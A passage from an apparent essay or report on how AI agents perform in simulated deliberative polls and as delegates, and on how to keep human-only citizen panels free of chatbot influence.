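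The agents often agreed on wrong answers. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3-14B, a model from another family, also agreed too often.

The error may change direction between topics, so a researcher can't fix it by subtracting 40 points from every simulated consensus. In a replay of five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, a question of value, the agents converged less than the students had. That result is tentative because the study had only 20 participants.

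*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) provides more direct evidence on public policy. It uses South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built agents from the profiles of real respondents, but the agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. In controlled experiments, agents changed their positions by similar amounts even when they couldn't see each other's contributions, so changes that appear to come from discussion may have little to do with it. The researchers suggest using such agents to find arguments and perspectives instead of simulating the public.

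AI delegates like Habermolt's have a similar weakness. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. When a user makes a correction, the platform has no way to determine whether the agent misrepresented them or they have since changed their mind. Even a perfectly faithful delegate would mostly report what its user thought before deliberating, because the user is absent from the discussion. A researcher who wants considered judgments therefore needs people who have deliberated themselves. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegation changes users' own views.

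Simulated panels could still serve as the cheap score in the correction. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, concludes that simulated subjects can "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones. If simulated panels cost nothing and differed from human-only panels on 20% of questions, adding them with the best weight would make 50 human-only panels as informative as about 68. This modest gain could still be better value than AI-mediated panels of real people that differ on 15%.

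### Keeping human-only panels free of AI

All these corrections rely on human-only panels as the trusted standard. If members arrive already influenced by AI, that standard is contaminated too, and comparing human-only panels with AI-mediated ones will not reveal the contamination.

Supervised sessions can keep AI out of the deliberation itself. Members can meet in person, hand in their phones, and read a printed booklet. Experts and human fact-checkers, like those at America in One Room, can answer the questions that people might otherwise ask a chatbot. The people who prepare the event also have to avoid AI, since a booklet drafted with a language model could spread the model's leaning to every group. Online panels are much harder to supervise, because a moderator can't see a participant's other screen. At an event lasting several days, members can also consult a chatbot overnight. A panel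 that has to serve as the trusted standard may therefore have to give up much of the money saved by meeting online.

Recruitment is harder, because excluding everyone who uses AI would leave an unrepresentative panel, and the problem would grow as AI use spread. A better approach is to recruit a random sample, record how members use AI, and keep the topic secret until they arrive so they can't look it up in advance. The researcher can then compare frequent users with others, though the two groups will also differ in age, education and interest in politics.

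An experiment would give a clearer answer. Some weeks before the panel meets, the researcher could ask a random half of the members to stop using chatbots for political questions. If the two halves reached the same conclusions, recent chatbot use probably isn't causing large errors. However, the experiment can't remove older influence, and some members will ignore the request. A longer break might remove more of that influence, since the persuasion effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months, but a panel is unlikely to abstain for that long.

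Participants in deliberative polls held before ChatGPT's release in 2022 could not have consulted it, so those polls avoid the contamination. But public opinion may have changed since then, and the debating models' training data may include the published results. A researcher using these polls as reference standards would have to choose questions whose circumstances have changed little and check whether the models can recall the results.
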